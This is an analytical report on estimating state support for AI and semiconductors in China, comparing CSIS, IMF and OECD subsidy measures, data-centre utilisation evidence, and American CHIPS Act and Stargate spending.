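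Unsuitable capacity is the easiest to overlook because high utilisation makes it look like a success. An ordinary data centre full of web servers raises the national rack occupancy rate but can't train a large model. Ordinary computing makes up only about 4 percent of China's capacity measured in calculations per second, according to 郭, but it takes up a much larger share of racks. A rival worried about frontier models should therefore ignore rack counts and look for large clusters of a single, capable chip. For a rival concerned with how widely Chinese businesses use AI, smaller centres that process requests all day matter more.

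### What satellites, power data and purchases can add

Satellite images are useful for identifying unbuilt data centres. They can show when construction began, whether it stopped, and whether the site has a substation and cooling equipment, but not whether there are chips inside. In Ulanqab, 刘 and 李 walked around a campus with five four-storey buildings that an analyst might well have counted as finished from satellite images. They set off an alarm near the gate, but nobody came. The site was not yet in use and had no chips or guards.

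Electricity use is better evidence that the machines are running. Ulanqab's data centres used 3.3 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 90 percent more than a year earlier, according to 腾讯财经. That is an average draw of about 760 megawatts, of which the computers drew about 630 if cooling and other overheads took a sixth, in line with the efficiency that local operators report. The city had around 1,200 megawatts of capacity online in 2025, so average use was roughly half of that, and a somewhat smaller share of the capacity online by mid-2026. Even busy servers rarely draw their full rated power. These figures make it unlikely that the city's data centres are empty, but they don't show how much of the electricity went to useful work, or to AI rather than video storage.

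Most places don't publish figures like these. Data centres use only 1.68 percent of China's electricity, according to The Strategist, so a few idle ones would not show up in provincial statistics. An analyst needs readings from a single park or power line.

Purchase records can show some of what satellites miss, because a tender may name the chip, the number of servers and the price. 赛格大道 counts 458 tenders related to AI data centres in 2024, some from counties and small towns. But a centre can issue several tenders, and a tender is only a request for bids, so analysts need the contract award and preferably proof of delivery. Delivered equipment may still sit unused, as the unopened boxes at Lotus Holdings show. Private companies don't have to publish tenders, so procurement records cover the struggling local centres much better than the busy ones run by China's largest technology companies.

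## Estimates of total state support and of what it achieves

*Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy 2022), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that China's industrial support in 2019 was at least 1.73 percent of economic output, or about 1.7 trillion yuan. Guidance funds dominate the headlines but made up only about 4 percent of that total. Most of the support reached companies as cheap loans, grants, tax refunds and cheap land. Governments rarely announce a total for any of these, so adding up fund announcements misses most of the support.

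### Support that no fund announces

The CSIS researchers tried to count only what a company gains beyond what market terms would give it. If a company borrows 100 million yuan at 3 percent when a commercial lender would charge 5 percent, the support is 2 million yuan a year, not 100 million. The table gives their main estimates.

| Kind of support | Billion yuan, 2019 | What the researchers counted |
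|---|---|---|
| Cheap credit | 509 | Mainly the lower interest that state enterprises pay |
| Direct subsidies | 437 | Grants to state enterprises and listed private companies |
| Tax and fee refunds | 410 | Refunds to the same companies |
| Cheap land | 206 | Gap between negotiated and market prices |
| State investment funds | 70 (2018) | A tenth of the money the funds were likely to invest |
| Late payment by state enterprises | 38 | Interest they save by making private suppliers wait |
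| Debt swapped for shares | 4.5 | Interest the companies no longer pay |

The rows for subsidies and tax refunds overlap with two smaller items, research tax relief and state-funded business research. DiPippo and colleagues subtracted the overlap from their total.

Listed companies have to disclose the subsidies they receive. The researchers could scale these figures up to all state enterprises because the finance ministry publishes those enterprises' total sales. It publishes no such total for private companies, so the researchers counted unlisted private companies, including most AI start-ups, as receiving no grants or tax refunds.

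The fund estimate is the least certain. The researchers averaged three years of fundraising, which came to about 700 billion yuan a year, and assumed that the funds pay 10 percent too much for their shares. They used the same 10 percent for every country because state funds rarely disclose what they pay. At 30 percent, the funds' contribution would be 210 billion yuan instead of 70 billion. A rival that wants to know how much cash companies have to spend should count all of the 700 billion that the funds actually invested.

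The table excludes state purchasing, which DiPippo and colleagues think may be the largest tool they left out. Even an order at the market price helps a young company gain experience and spread its costs over more units. State enterprises outside finance had revenue equal to 66 percent of China's output in 2021, so officials can create a large market by telling them what to buy. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso 2026) reports that officials increasingly do this for new technologies, including AI.

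Cheap electricity is a weaker part of the case. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* found no evidence that China subsidises energy more widely than other countries, though it found that industrial land is systematically cheap. But electricity matters more to a data centre than to most factories. At the rate Ulanqab's data centres used electricity in early 2026, a discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save them about 660 million yuan a year. The city's low price partly reflects cheap wind power, which is an advantage of the site rather than a subsidy.

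### Why the totals differ

In *Industrial Policy in China*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that support for favoured sectors costs about 4 percent of output a year, more than twice the CSIS figure. They used company accounts and the land registry to count cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land, and found that tax benefits make up a growing share. In an economy of roughly 140 trillion yuan, 4 percent is 5.6 trillion yuan a year, so the entire registered capital of Big Fund III would cover about three weeks of this support.

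The CSIS total is lower partly because its researchers chose the cautious option wherever data were missing, as with unlisted private companies. Their land estimate was 0.21 percent of output, whereas earlier IMF work had found more than 1 percent for 2010 to 2015. The Wire China reports that Scott Kennedy, one of the three researchers, has since raised his estimate, mainly because of financial tools such as guidance funds and cheap credit. The IMF uses 4 percent as a working figure. Its China chief proposed in February 2026 that Beijing cut the support to about 2 percent, according to Semafor's *IMF urges China to halve industrial subsidies* (2026).

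The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, measures state support company by company. Its database, opened to the public in June (OECD 2026), covers grants, tax concessions and cheap loans to 525 of the world's largest industrial firms from 2005 to 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese firms received support worth nearly 2.5 percent of their revenue on average, compared with 0.9 percent in North America and under 0.5 percent in Europe. The Chinese figure was 3.1 percent in 2024, according to *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

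| Estimate | Coverage | Result for China | Treatment of state funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Whole economy, 2019 | At least 1.73% of output | Counts a tenth of investment |
| IMF | Favoured sectors, yearly | About 4% of output | Not among the items counted |
| OECD | 147 large Chinese firms, 2005–2024 | Nearly 2.5% of firms' revenue | Not yet counted |

The OECD result is a share of sales, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. All three still point to unusually heavy support. In the CSIS comparison of eight economies, South Korea ranked second, spending less than 0.7 percent of output, and the United States spent less than 0.4 percent.

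An estimate of what companies received avoids the main problem with announcements, that the money may never arrive. But it relies on company accounts, which have become less informative. The OECD notes that many Chinese companies now publish a single sum instead of listing each grant, and several large state aerospace groups no longer put their accounts online. A future fall in measured support could therefore mean only that companies are disclosing less.

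China's Commerce Ministry rejected the findings within days. It said that the OECD's definition of subsidies "lacks a unified standard" and that the report overlooks Chinese firms' scale and efficiency, according to the South China Morning Post.

### The argument over cheap loans

Zhu and Guo, two economists at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Beijing think tank, raise a more detailed objection in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They point out that the OECD's estimate of state support for Chinese firms, 2.4 percent of revenue, includes 1.6 percentage points from cheap loans. Without the loans, Chinese firms would get 0.8 percent, slightly less than North American firms.

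The size of the loan subsidy depends on what a normal loan would cost. According to Zhu and Guo, the OECD treats China's benchmark loan prime rate as the rate for the safest borrowers and adds a premium for risk. But 48.8 percent of loans in March 2026 were priced below the benchmark, so Zhu and Guo argue that it is closer to an average rate. VoxChina's *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick* also warns that the choice of benchmark can magnify the gap between China and other countries.

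They are right that the benchmark matters. If it is one percentage point too high, every 100 billion yuan of loans adds a billion yuan a year of subsidy that doesn't exist. But state-owned banks make most of these loans, so their usual rates don't show what a commercial lender would charge. DiPippo and colleagues avoided the benchmark by comparing state enterprises with private ones. State enterprises paid about 1.4 percentage points less on bonds and 0.5 points less on bank loans, and cheap credit was still the largest item in the total. So the loan subsidy is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the OECD's single figure suggests.

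The dispute matters less for chips and AI than for steel. The OECD itself finds that cheap loans are small in technology industries, which rely more on selling shares than on borrowing. Zhu and Guo find the same in the accounts of more than 5,300 listed companies. "New economy" companies, which include those in chips and computing, raised 60 to 75 percent of their outside finance by selling shares and received only about a third of government subsidies.

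Zhu and Guo treat share sales as market finance and conclude that subsidies can't explain these industries' growth. But state investors now supply most of the money in Chinese private equity and venture capital, and officials give companies in favoured sectors priority for stock exchange listings. Companies that raise money by selling shares may therefore still be receiving state support that neither the OECD database nor Zhu and Guo's subsidy figures cover.

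Their data do show that direct subsidies to listed companies fell from 227.2 billion yuan in 2022 to 175.8 billion in 2025. RAND, an American research organisation, also finds that subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have levelled off or declined since about 2022, as local governments ran short of money. Beijing has turned more to investment funds, directed lending and instructions to buy particular products. A larger announced fund may therefore replace an older subsidy instead of adding to it.

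### How much goes to chips and AI

None of the three estimates gives a separate figure for AI. An AI company may be registered as a software business, a robot maker or a telecoms operator, and a research tax break helps all of them. Kennedy told The Wire China that Beijing supports "hundreds of industries", so assigning even a tenth of the IMF's 5.6 trillion yuan to AI would be a guess.

Support for chips is easier to estimate because the OECD treats them as a separate industry. Support for Chinese chip firms reached nearly 10 percent of revenue in 2021 and 2022, while the long-run world average was just over 2 percent. At 10 percent of revenue, support for the 128 chip companies on Shanghai's STAR Market would total about 36 billion yuan a year, slightly more than Big Fund III would receive annually if its funding were spread evenly over ten years. Unannounced support could therefore be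 as large as the country's best-known chip fund.

That is probably near the top of the range. SMIC's subsidies fell from nearly 5 percent of revenue in 2018 to 2.3 percent in 2025, according to Zhu and Guo. At 2.3 percent, the 128 companies would get about 8 billion yuan, but this lower rate covers only government subsidies, not tax concessions or cheap loans.

Neither figure includes the money the state gives up by accepting poor returns on its shares, an amount that used to be very large. OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* examined 21 chip firms around the world and found more than $50 billion of support of all kinds between 2014 and 2018. Of the support that came through shares, 86 percent went to Chinese firms. According to OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies*, support for chip firms has risen in most regions since at least 2020, though firms based in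 China still get the most relative to their revenue.

### Bank pledges and a swap programme

Beijing could add money fastest through banks. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists four main sources of AI finance in 2025: the state-dominated banking system, company investment, government budgets, and equity markets together with state funds. Boullenois and colleagues describe how the authorities steer lending through "relending" facilities, in which the central bank lends at low interest rates to commercial banks that then lend to chosen industries.

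China's policy banks, which exist to carry out government policy, play a smaller part than their size suggests. The China Development Bank had 13 trillion yuan of loans in 2020, but only 6 percent went to manufacturing, DiPippo and colleagues found. Most of the rest paid for urban renewal, transport and other infrastructure. Ordinary commercial banks are the main lenders to Chinese companies.

In January 2025, Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. A pledge like this is a ceiling on future lending. Companies have to apply for the loans, the bank has to approve them, and the borrowers have to repay them. If the bank lent the whole trillion at half a percentage point below the normal rate, the subsidy would be 5 billion yuan a year. The loans would still matter to a company that could not borrow elsewhere.

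An older programme shows how far take-up can fall behind signed agreements. In 2016 Beijing began encouraging banks to swap the debts of struggling companies for shares. By April 2019, banks had signed agreements worth 2.3 trillion yuan but carried out only 910 billion, or 40 percent, probably because they disliked the terms. DiPippo and colleagues valued the support at 4.5 billion yuan a year, about one five-hundredth of the signed total. Their estimate may be too low for companies that would otherwise have gone bankrupt, but a rival could still greatly overestimate the subsidy by relying on the headline amount.

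### What companies are spending now

Company accounts are a better guide to how large China's AI programme is today. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, September 2026) surveys 13 companies. It projects that their capital expenditure on AI infrastructure will rise 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and another 39 percent in 2027, to nearly 1.3 trillion yuan.

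| Group | Companies | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud and internet companies | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Private |
| Telecoms operators | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Central state enterprises |
| Equipment maker | Huawei | Owned by its employees, according to Huawei |
| AI labs | Zhipu AI, MiniMax | Private, with outside investors |
| Data-centre operators | GDS, VNET, RangeIDC, Aofei | Mostly private |

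Only three of the 13 companies are plainly state-owned, though some of the others have state shareholders. Rhodium Group describes all 13 as listed, but Huawei is not. The 932 billion yuan also seems to include spending by a company outside the 13, TikTok's founder ByteDance, because Rhodium Group names ByteDance's larger spending plan as the biggest contributor to this year's growth.

Capital expenditure is a better measure of current scale than a fund's target because it covers a single year, in which the company is already buying chips and buildings. If Big Fund III received its money in equal yearly amounts, it would get 34 billion yuan this year, less than 4 percent of the 932 billion these companies expect to spend. The 932 billion is a forecast based on the companies' own guidance, and actual spending could fall short of it, as happens with other announcements. Alibaba, Tencent and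 Baidu had spent 208 billion by the end of June, more than observers expected at the start of the year.

Company accounts can also understate the effort. Tencent reported 59 billion yuan of capital expenditure in the second quarter, but that excludes about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments recorded elsewhere in its accounts. Rivals measuring state effort, though, should not treat the whole 932 billion as state money, because private companies will spend much of it for commercial reasons.

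### The gap with the United States

Rhodium Group estimates American data-centre investment in 2026 at around $800 billion, against $139 billion for China, and puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. A year earlier the American figure was about ten times the Chinese one, according to a Rhodium Group estimate in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). If the two estimates use the same definitions, China may be catching up in relative terms, even though the gap in dollars is growing.

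Goldman Sachs argues that such comparisons make China look weaker than it is, because data centres cost much less to build in China and the state leads a large part of the investment. It expects four Chinese internet companies to spend $100 billion in 2026 and five American ones to spend more than $750 billion, but it estimates that China's installed data-centre capacity in mid-2025 was 60 percent of America's.

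Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. That is 43 percent of the US figure, still well above China's share of spending. Part of the difference arises because capacity includes data centres from earlier years, many of which hold ordinary servers, whereas this year's spending goes largely on expensive AI chips. That part does not reflect cheap construction or hidden state money. China can therefore have nearly half as much data-centre power as the United States but a far smaller share of the computing used to train frontier models. Estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15, according to the paper, so a rival should be wary of any single ratio.

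Rhodium Group expects any further state investment to stay focused on chips rather than on the labs that build leading models. But state investors have been buying stakes in labs. China Daily reported that a Beijing AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and China Mobile had become shareholders of Moonshot AI. WireScreen (2026), which tracks company ownership, traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, some of them through several layers of ownership.

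China Daily also reported that the state chip fund was in talks to lead a DeepSeek round of more than 50 billion yuan. The national AI fund's 980 million yuan was about 2 percent of that amount, though other state bodies may have taken part. The evidence so far fits Rhodium Group's view of where most of the state's money goes, but the state may gain influence over the labs without paying for much of their computing.

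### What government venture capital did for companies

Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have made the best attempt to trace state money to individual AI companies. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries over a decade, 23 percent of it in AI.

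The economists combined the Zero2IPO database with another venture database and company registry records for 2000 to 2023. They traced money from 1,863 government funds through 6,514 intermediate funds and linked more than 90 percent of investments to specific companies. They identified over 9,000 AI companies by searching registration records for AI-related words, then compared government investments with 331,302 private ones.

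The AI share comes to about $210 billion, or $23 million per company on average. The summary also mentions 1.4 million AI-related firms, but that count must use a much broader definition, since it would make the average only $150,000.

The $912 billion is slightly more than the $895 billion that investors had committed to all guidance funds outside infrastructure partnerships by the end of 2024, and funds can't normally invest more than investors have committed. The total may include money from partners further down the investment chain, or promised money that had not yet been transferred. A rival should treat it as an upper estimate of what companies received and not add it to the guidance-fund totals.

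Government funds tended to choose weaker AI companies than private investors did, as measured by software output before the investment. The government-backed companies then grew faster than the privately backed ones, and by 2023 they had increased their software output by 500 percent, though the privately backed companies still produced more in total. High percentage growth is easier from a low starting point. A company that goes from one product to six grows 500 percent, while one that goes from ten to forty grows 300 percent but adds six times as many products.

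Companies also did better with money from a local government fund than from a distant one, perhaps because local officials knew the companies. This is evidence against the view that local funds only waste money. But officials may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway, or also helped them with orders and cheap offices, so the investment may not have caused all of the growth.

Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private money, 71 percent got government money first. The order alone doesn't prove that government money attracted private investors, since government funds may invest at an earlier stage. Stronger evidence is that private money was more likely to follow when the government investor was from the company's hometown, especially if the company had little software to show. The summary doesn't show whether the gains were worth the cost.

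### Do subsidies raise productivity?

China's industrial policy does not appear to benefit its economy as a whole. Garcia-Macia and colleagues modelled how the policy moves workers and capital between sectors, and estimated that it lowers China's overall productivity by about 1.2 percent. Companies in favoured sectors take on more workers and capital than they can use well, which leaves less for other sectors. The IMF's China chief said the policy had enabled innovation but that "overall the impact on the economy has been negative."

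A policy can hurt productivity and still help an industry take customers from foreign rivals. According to the South China Morning Post, the OECD attributes almost 60 percent of Chinese firms' gains in global market share between 2005 and 2023 to subsidies, compared with a world average of 22 percent. This estimate includes the disputed loan subsidies, so it may be too high. A rival government mainly needs to know whether the industry will become a strong competitor, and the loss to Chinese taxpayers is a poor predictor of that.

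### Electric vehicles and the case for waste

China's electric-vehicle industry is the usual example of a wasteful programme that worked. Wang writes that about 500 electric-vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and that roughly 400 of them closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors had cut their costs in a price war and were hard to beat abroad. In 2025 BYD, the world's largest producer, sold about 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla. An analyst who had judged the programme by its 80 percent failure rate would have missed BYD's rise.

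The support was also much broader than investment funds. Kennedy's estimates in *Red Ink* add up to about 950 billion yuan from 2009 to 2021, including rebates on each car, sales-tax exemptions, research money, charging points and government purchases. Shenzhen had more than 16,000 electric buses by 2017, most of them from BYD, which is based in the city. At BYD's 2015 price of 1.58 million yuan per bus, a fleet that size would cost about 25 billion yuan. Kennedy's total counts government purchases in full, although the cities got vehicles for their money.

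Zhu and Guo doubt that subsidies explain BYD's success, because subsidies came to only 0.55 percent of its revenue from 2018 to 2025. But that period leaves out BYD's early years, when it depended more on subsidies. A company's reported subsidies also probably leave out rebates the company books as sales, tax exemptions for its customers and orders from city bus companies.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects that industrial policy produces far more losers than winners. It points to China's aircraft and chip industries and questions whether even electric vehicles are a success. Studying only industries that did well makes waste look harmless. The electric-vehicle case shows that an industry can succeed despite waste, but not how often that happens.

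Wang argues that AI is on the same path. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and the price war among their developers cut the cost of using a model by more than 90 percent. Model use on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for 2024. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in two years, yet Chinese models now make up around 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

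The comparison holds best for the spread of cheap AI. Price competition brings AI models to more users, as it did with cars, and engineers from a failed developer can join one that survives. The comparison is weaker for profits. BYD earns money on every car it exports, but a company that lets anyone download its model has to earn money from other services. BOFIT says this is why the Chinese AI industry's profitability is weak.

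Carmakers received a rebate only when someone bought a car, and after 2016 Beijing increasingly tied the money to better batteries. AI investment funds pay before a company has customers, so they eliminate bad projects more slowly. The 130 model developers also had to share a limited supply of advanced chips, whereas the 500 carmakers could all buy batteries at home. Wang quotes Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, who called the contest between the developers "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power." Such waste may speed up adoption while slowing development of the most advanced models.

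### Chips and finance as limits

Political will isn't what holds Chinese AI back, so Beijing's willingness to waste money on this scale doesn't mean it can close the gap with American spending simply by deciding to. Rhodium Group reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu wanted more advanced chips than they could get, and that Tencent's capital expenditure fell for part of 2025 as a result. Supply improved in 2026, as SMIC produced more and access to Nvidia's H200 chip became easier, and spending is on course to double that year. That timing suggests that chips had been a tighter limit than money.

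Money is becoming tighter for Chinese AI companies as chips become easier to buy. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025, but were 16 billion short in the first half of 2026. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75 percent in the April to June quarter while its profit fell 75 percent, and that it later sold $10.2 billion of new shares. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Logan Wright expects finance to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. DeepSeek's founder has said that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models."

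American companies have a similar cash problem but can borrow more easily. The five largest raised $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, mainly through long-term bonds. Their Chinese counterparts rely on bank loans and share sales, and the STAR 50 index of Chinese technology companies has fallen 43 percent since late July. Revenue from AI labs covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending.

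Stan also compares private AI investment last year of $12.4 billion in China with $285.9 billion in the United States. This comparison exaggerates the difference in total funding because the state supplies so much of China's venture capital. Wang argues that funding doesn't limit Chinese AI and that companies need more customers. Wang and Wright could both be right, because Wang is writing mainly about start-ups, which need millions or billions of yuan, while Wright is concerned with data centres, which need hundreds of billions.

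The state can ease a shortage of money more easily than a shortage of chips. Beijing could tell its banks to lend to Alibaba next month, though this would mean more bad loans later, but it can't order SMIC to make chips that SMIC lacks the machines to produce. Washington moved in November to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and Tencent and Alibaba warned that the new curbs would slow their growth in AI. While chips are the tighter limit, a new state fund will do little for China's computing power until domestic factories expand. If chips become plentiful and companies run short of cash, an announced fund of the same size could lead to working data centres much sooner.

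## The same gap in American, European and Gulf programmes

Slow payment also happens outside China. By April 2026, nearly four years after Congress passed the CHIPS Act to bring chipmaking back to the United States, the government had paid out $13.1 billion of the act's $39 billion for factories, or about a third. Stargate, an American data-centre venture announced at $500 billion, had perhaps 5 or 6 percent of that sum in working equipment after 22 months. The causes differ from those in China, and so does how much outsiders can check.

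### The CHIPS Act's factory money

Many headlines in 2022 put the CHIPS and Science Act at $280 billion. Most of that was spending the law authorised for science agencies but did not appropriate. It appropriated $50 billion for the Commerce Department's chip programmes, of which $39 billion was for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research.

The fullest account of what happened next is *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. A military programme took $3.5 billion of the factory money, leaving $35.5 billion. By mid-July 2026 Commerce had awarded $31.7 billion of that, or 89 percent, to 24 companies for 49 projects. It had also awarded $6.8 billion in loans. Chinese guidance funds had commitments for only 62 percent of their targets at the end of 2024, but they were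 still raising money, while Commerce was handing out money it already had.

Commerce normally pays when a company proves that it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. Low payouts are therefore to be expected in the early years, as they are for a young guidance fund. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out 42 percent of the money it had awarded. Nine of the 125 unfinished milestones were behind their expected dates, but none had missed its contractual deadline.

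Intel received $7.865 billion, or 60 percent of the payments, but this money is weaker evidence of construction than the rest. In August 2025 Commerce rewrote Intel's award and dropped the milestones the company had not yet reached. Under the new terms, Intel's six projects counted as complete once its eligible costs reached the amount of the award, which they already had. Without Intel, Commerce had paid about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22 percent.

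The Intel deal also explains most of a recent jump in payments. Commerce had paid $6 billion by July 2025, according to MeriTalk's report on an earlier GAO audit. Over the next nine months the total rose by about $7.1 billion, of which $5.7 billion was the balance of Intel's award (Congressional Research Service, *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, 2026) and only about $1.4 billion went to all the other companies combined.

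In return the government took 9.9 percent of Intel, a stake worth $8.9 billion at the time and $44.6 billion by mid-July 2026. It paid with the $5.7 billion and another $3.2 billion from the military programme. Intel had expected this money as grants, so the cash cost to the budget stayed the same, but the subsidy shrank because Intel had to give up shares. A rival should therefore subtract most of the $8.9 billion from its estimate of subsidies, but not from its estimate of cash spending.

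Commerce has since asked other companies for shares. USA Rare Earth gave equity worth $277 million in return for a grant of the same size, and warrants (rights to buy shares later) worth about $302 million in return for a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements and affiliates of Crucible Metals also gave equity. American chip funding is starting to look like the investments of a Chinese state fund, which makes "subsidies" harder to compare than in 2022.

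Some announced increases in investment involved little or no extra public money. The commerce secretary told senators in June 2025 that awards of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. The Congressional Research Service found that Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC got below that level by announcing larger investment plans, without returning any of their awards. Micron's award rose by $275 million. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements for 18 projects, but public records in June 2026 didn't show whether any had received a final award.

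The CHIPS totals also leave out a large part of the support. Companies can claim a tax credit of 35 percent, raised from 25 percent in 2025, on qualifying investment in chip factories if they start building before 31 December 2026. For TSMC and Micron, the credit could be worth more than eight times each company's award if all their spending qualified. The credit has no fixed total, so a rival that counted only the grants would underestimate American support, much as one that counted only the Big Funds would underestimate Chinese support.

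The prospect of subsidies also changed what companies did before they received any money. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies when the Senate passed an earlier bill in June 2021. But the wait for funding delayed some projects. Commerce made its first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the law was enacted, and TSMC gave uncertainty over funding as one reason for postponing its second Arizona factory by at least a year.

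### Research awards that Commerce cancelled

The act's research funding fared much worse. Between November 2023 and January 2025, Commerce signed agreements worth $7.4 billion with Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national chip research centre. Commerce cancelled them in August 2025, saying that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. Natcast laid off all its staff the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone on the costs of closing Natcast, such as leases.

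According to GAO, Commerce cancelled research awards totalling $7.8 billion out of the $11 billion. It had spent only $507 million, about 5 percent of the $11 billion, mostly on research inside its own agency. It paid one company working on chip packaging $11.3 million for milestones completed up to April 2025, but nothing for those completed over the next ten months. The company then stopped work.

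An American contract is therefore not always safer than a Chinese commitment. The appropriation survived, but a new administration changed who would receive the money and for what. A rival that counted the research centre as under way in January 2025 would have had to drop it within the year. County leaders in China also neglect their predecessors' funds, but few of them could cancel as much as the $7.4 billion that the new administration cancelled by letter.

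Commerce has since been committing the money to individual companies, usually in return for equity. By July 2026 it had awarded $900 million to three of them, including $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials. In September it signed awards of up to $775 million with five quantum computing companies (Hsiao, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, 2026). Awards of up to $389 million to four more companies, for power chips, followed in October (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). In November Commerce finalized awards to two more quantum companies, up to $100 million for Atom Computing (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026) and up to $38 million for Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award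 with Diraq*, 2026). These awards total about $2.2 billion, but most of the amounts are maximums.

Much of this money had made news before. GAO counted nine preliminary quantum awards worth about $2 billion in the summer, and the $913 million in final quantum awards that autumn probably came out of them, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice. Headlines can also obscure which stage an award has reached. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) reported on letters of intent, which come before a final award.

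### Stargate

President Trump presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, but the $500 billion was not American public money. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years", starting with $100 billion immediately. It names four initial shareholders: OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi and the only plainly state-backed investor of the four. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, called the $500 billion a goal.

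The joint venture itself seems to have done almost nothing. In early 2026 it had no staff and was developing no data centres, according to reporting by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had been arguing over who was responsible for what. An analyst who tracked only the joint venture would have recorded a complete failure.

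Meanwhile other companies were building data centres for OpenAI under the Stargate name. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found seven American sites in April 2026, with a combined planned capacity of over 9 gigawatts. All showed some activity, but only the one in Abilene, Texas, was running. Workers had begun clearing land there in May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event, so the announcement included a project that already existed.

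Epoch AI first estimated Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 gigawatts because it thought four of the eight buildings were working. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November, counts only two buildings for that month, with 206 megawatts for the computers. The third and fourth had looked complete in satellite images in March, but Oracle mentioned only 200 megawatts in a statement in late April. As in Ulanqab, a building that looked finished was poor evidence that the chips inside were running.

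The schedule also slipped. The third and fourth buildings were due to be finished in March 2026 under their permits, but they were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI estimates that they started up in late May. By either account the delay was a matter of months, which is short compared with the years that many Chinese projects have taken.

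Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 megawatts and its capital cost to $31.2 billion. But three weeks later Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete", so the safer figures are 618 megawatts and about $23.4 billion. That $23.4 billion is just under 5 percent of the $500 billion, with 46 percent of the four years gone. It is a minimum for total spending, because it leaves out what the companies have paid for unfinished sites.

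Most of the rest was due late in the period. The site in Milam County, Texas, had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will reach full capacity at the end of 2028. The campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is further along. It received a permit for 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines on 19 November, according to Thomas (2026) in Cleanview's newsletter. Construction was already well under way by then, although the earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs.

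OpenAI measures progress at an earlier stage. In April it announced that it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029 (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). At the time, about 0.2 gigawatts of computers were running at Abilene. Secured capacity is most comparable to Ulanqab's signed contracts, only about a quarter of which had official approval. In August OpenAI leased another planned 10-gigawatt campus, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The lease could double the secured total without adding any working chips that year.

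Financing has advanced further than construction. In November Oracle announced that it had enough money to fulfil its contract with OpenAI. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) links the statement to a new $20 billion. Oracle depends on lenders, so it has good reason to sound confident, and some of the funding is credit from its own suppliers. The statement also covers only Oracle's part, and SoftBank was to own the hardware at two of the seven sites.

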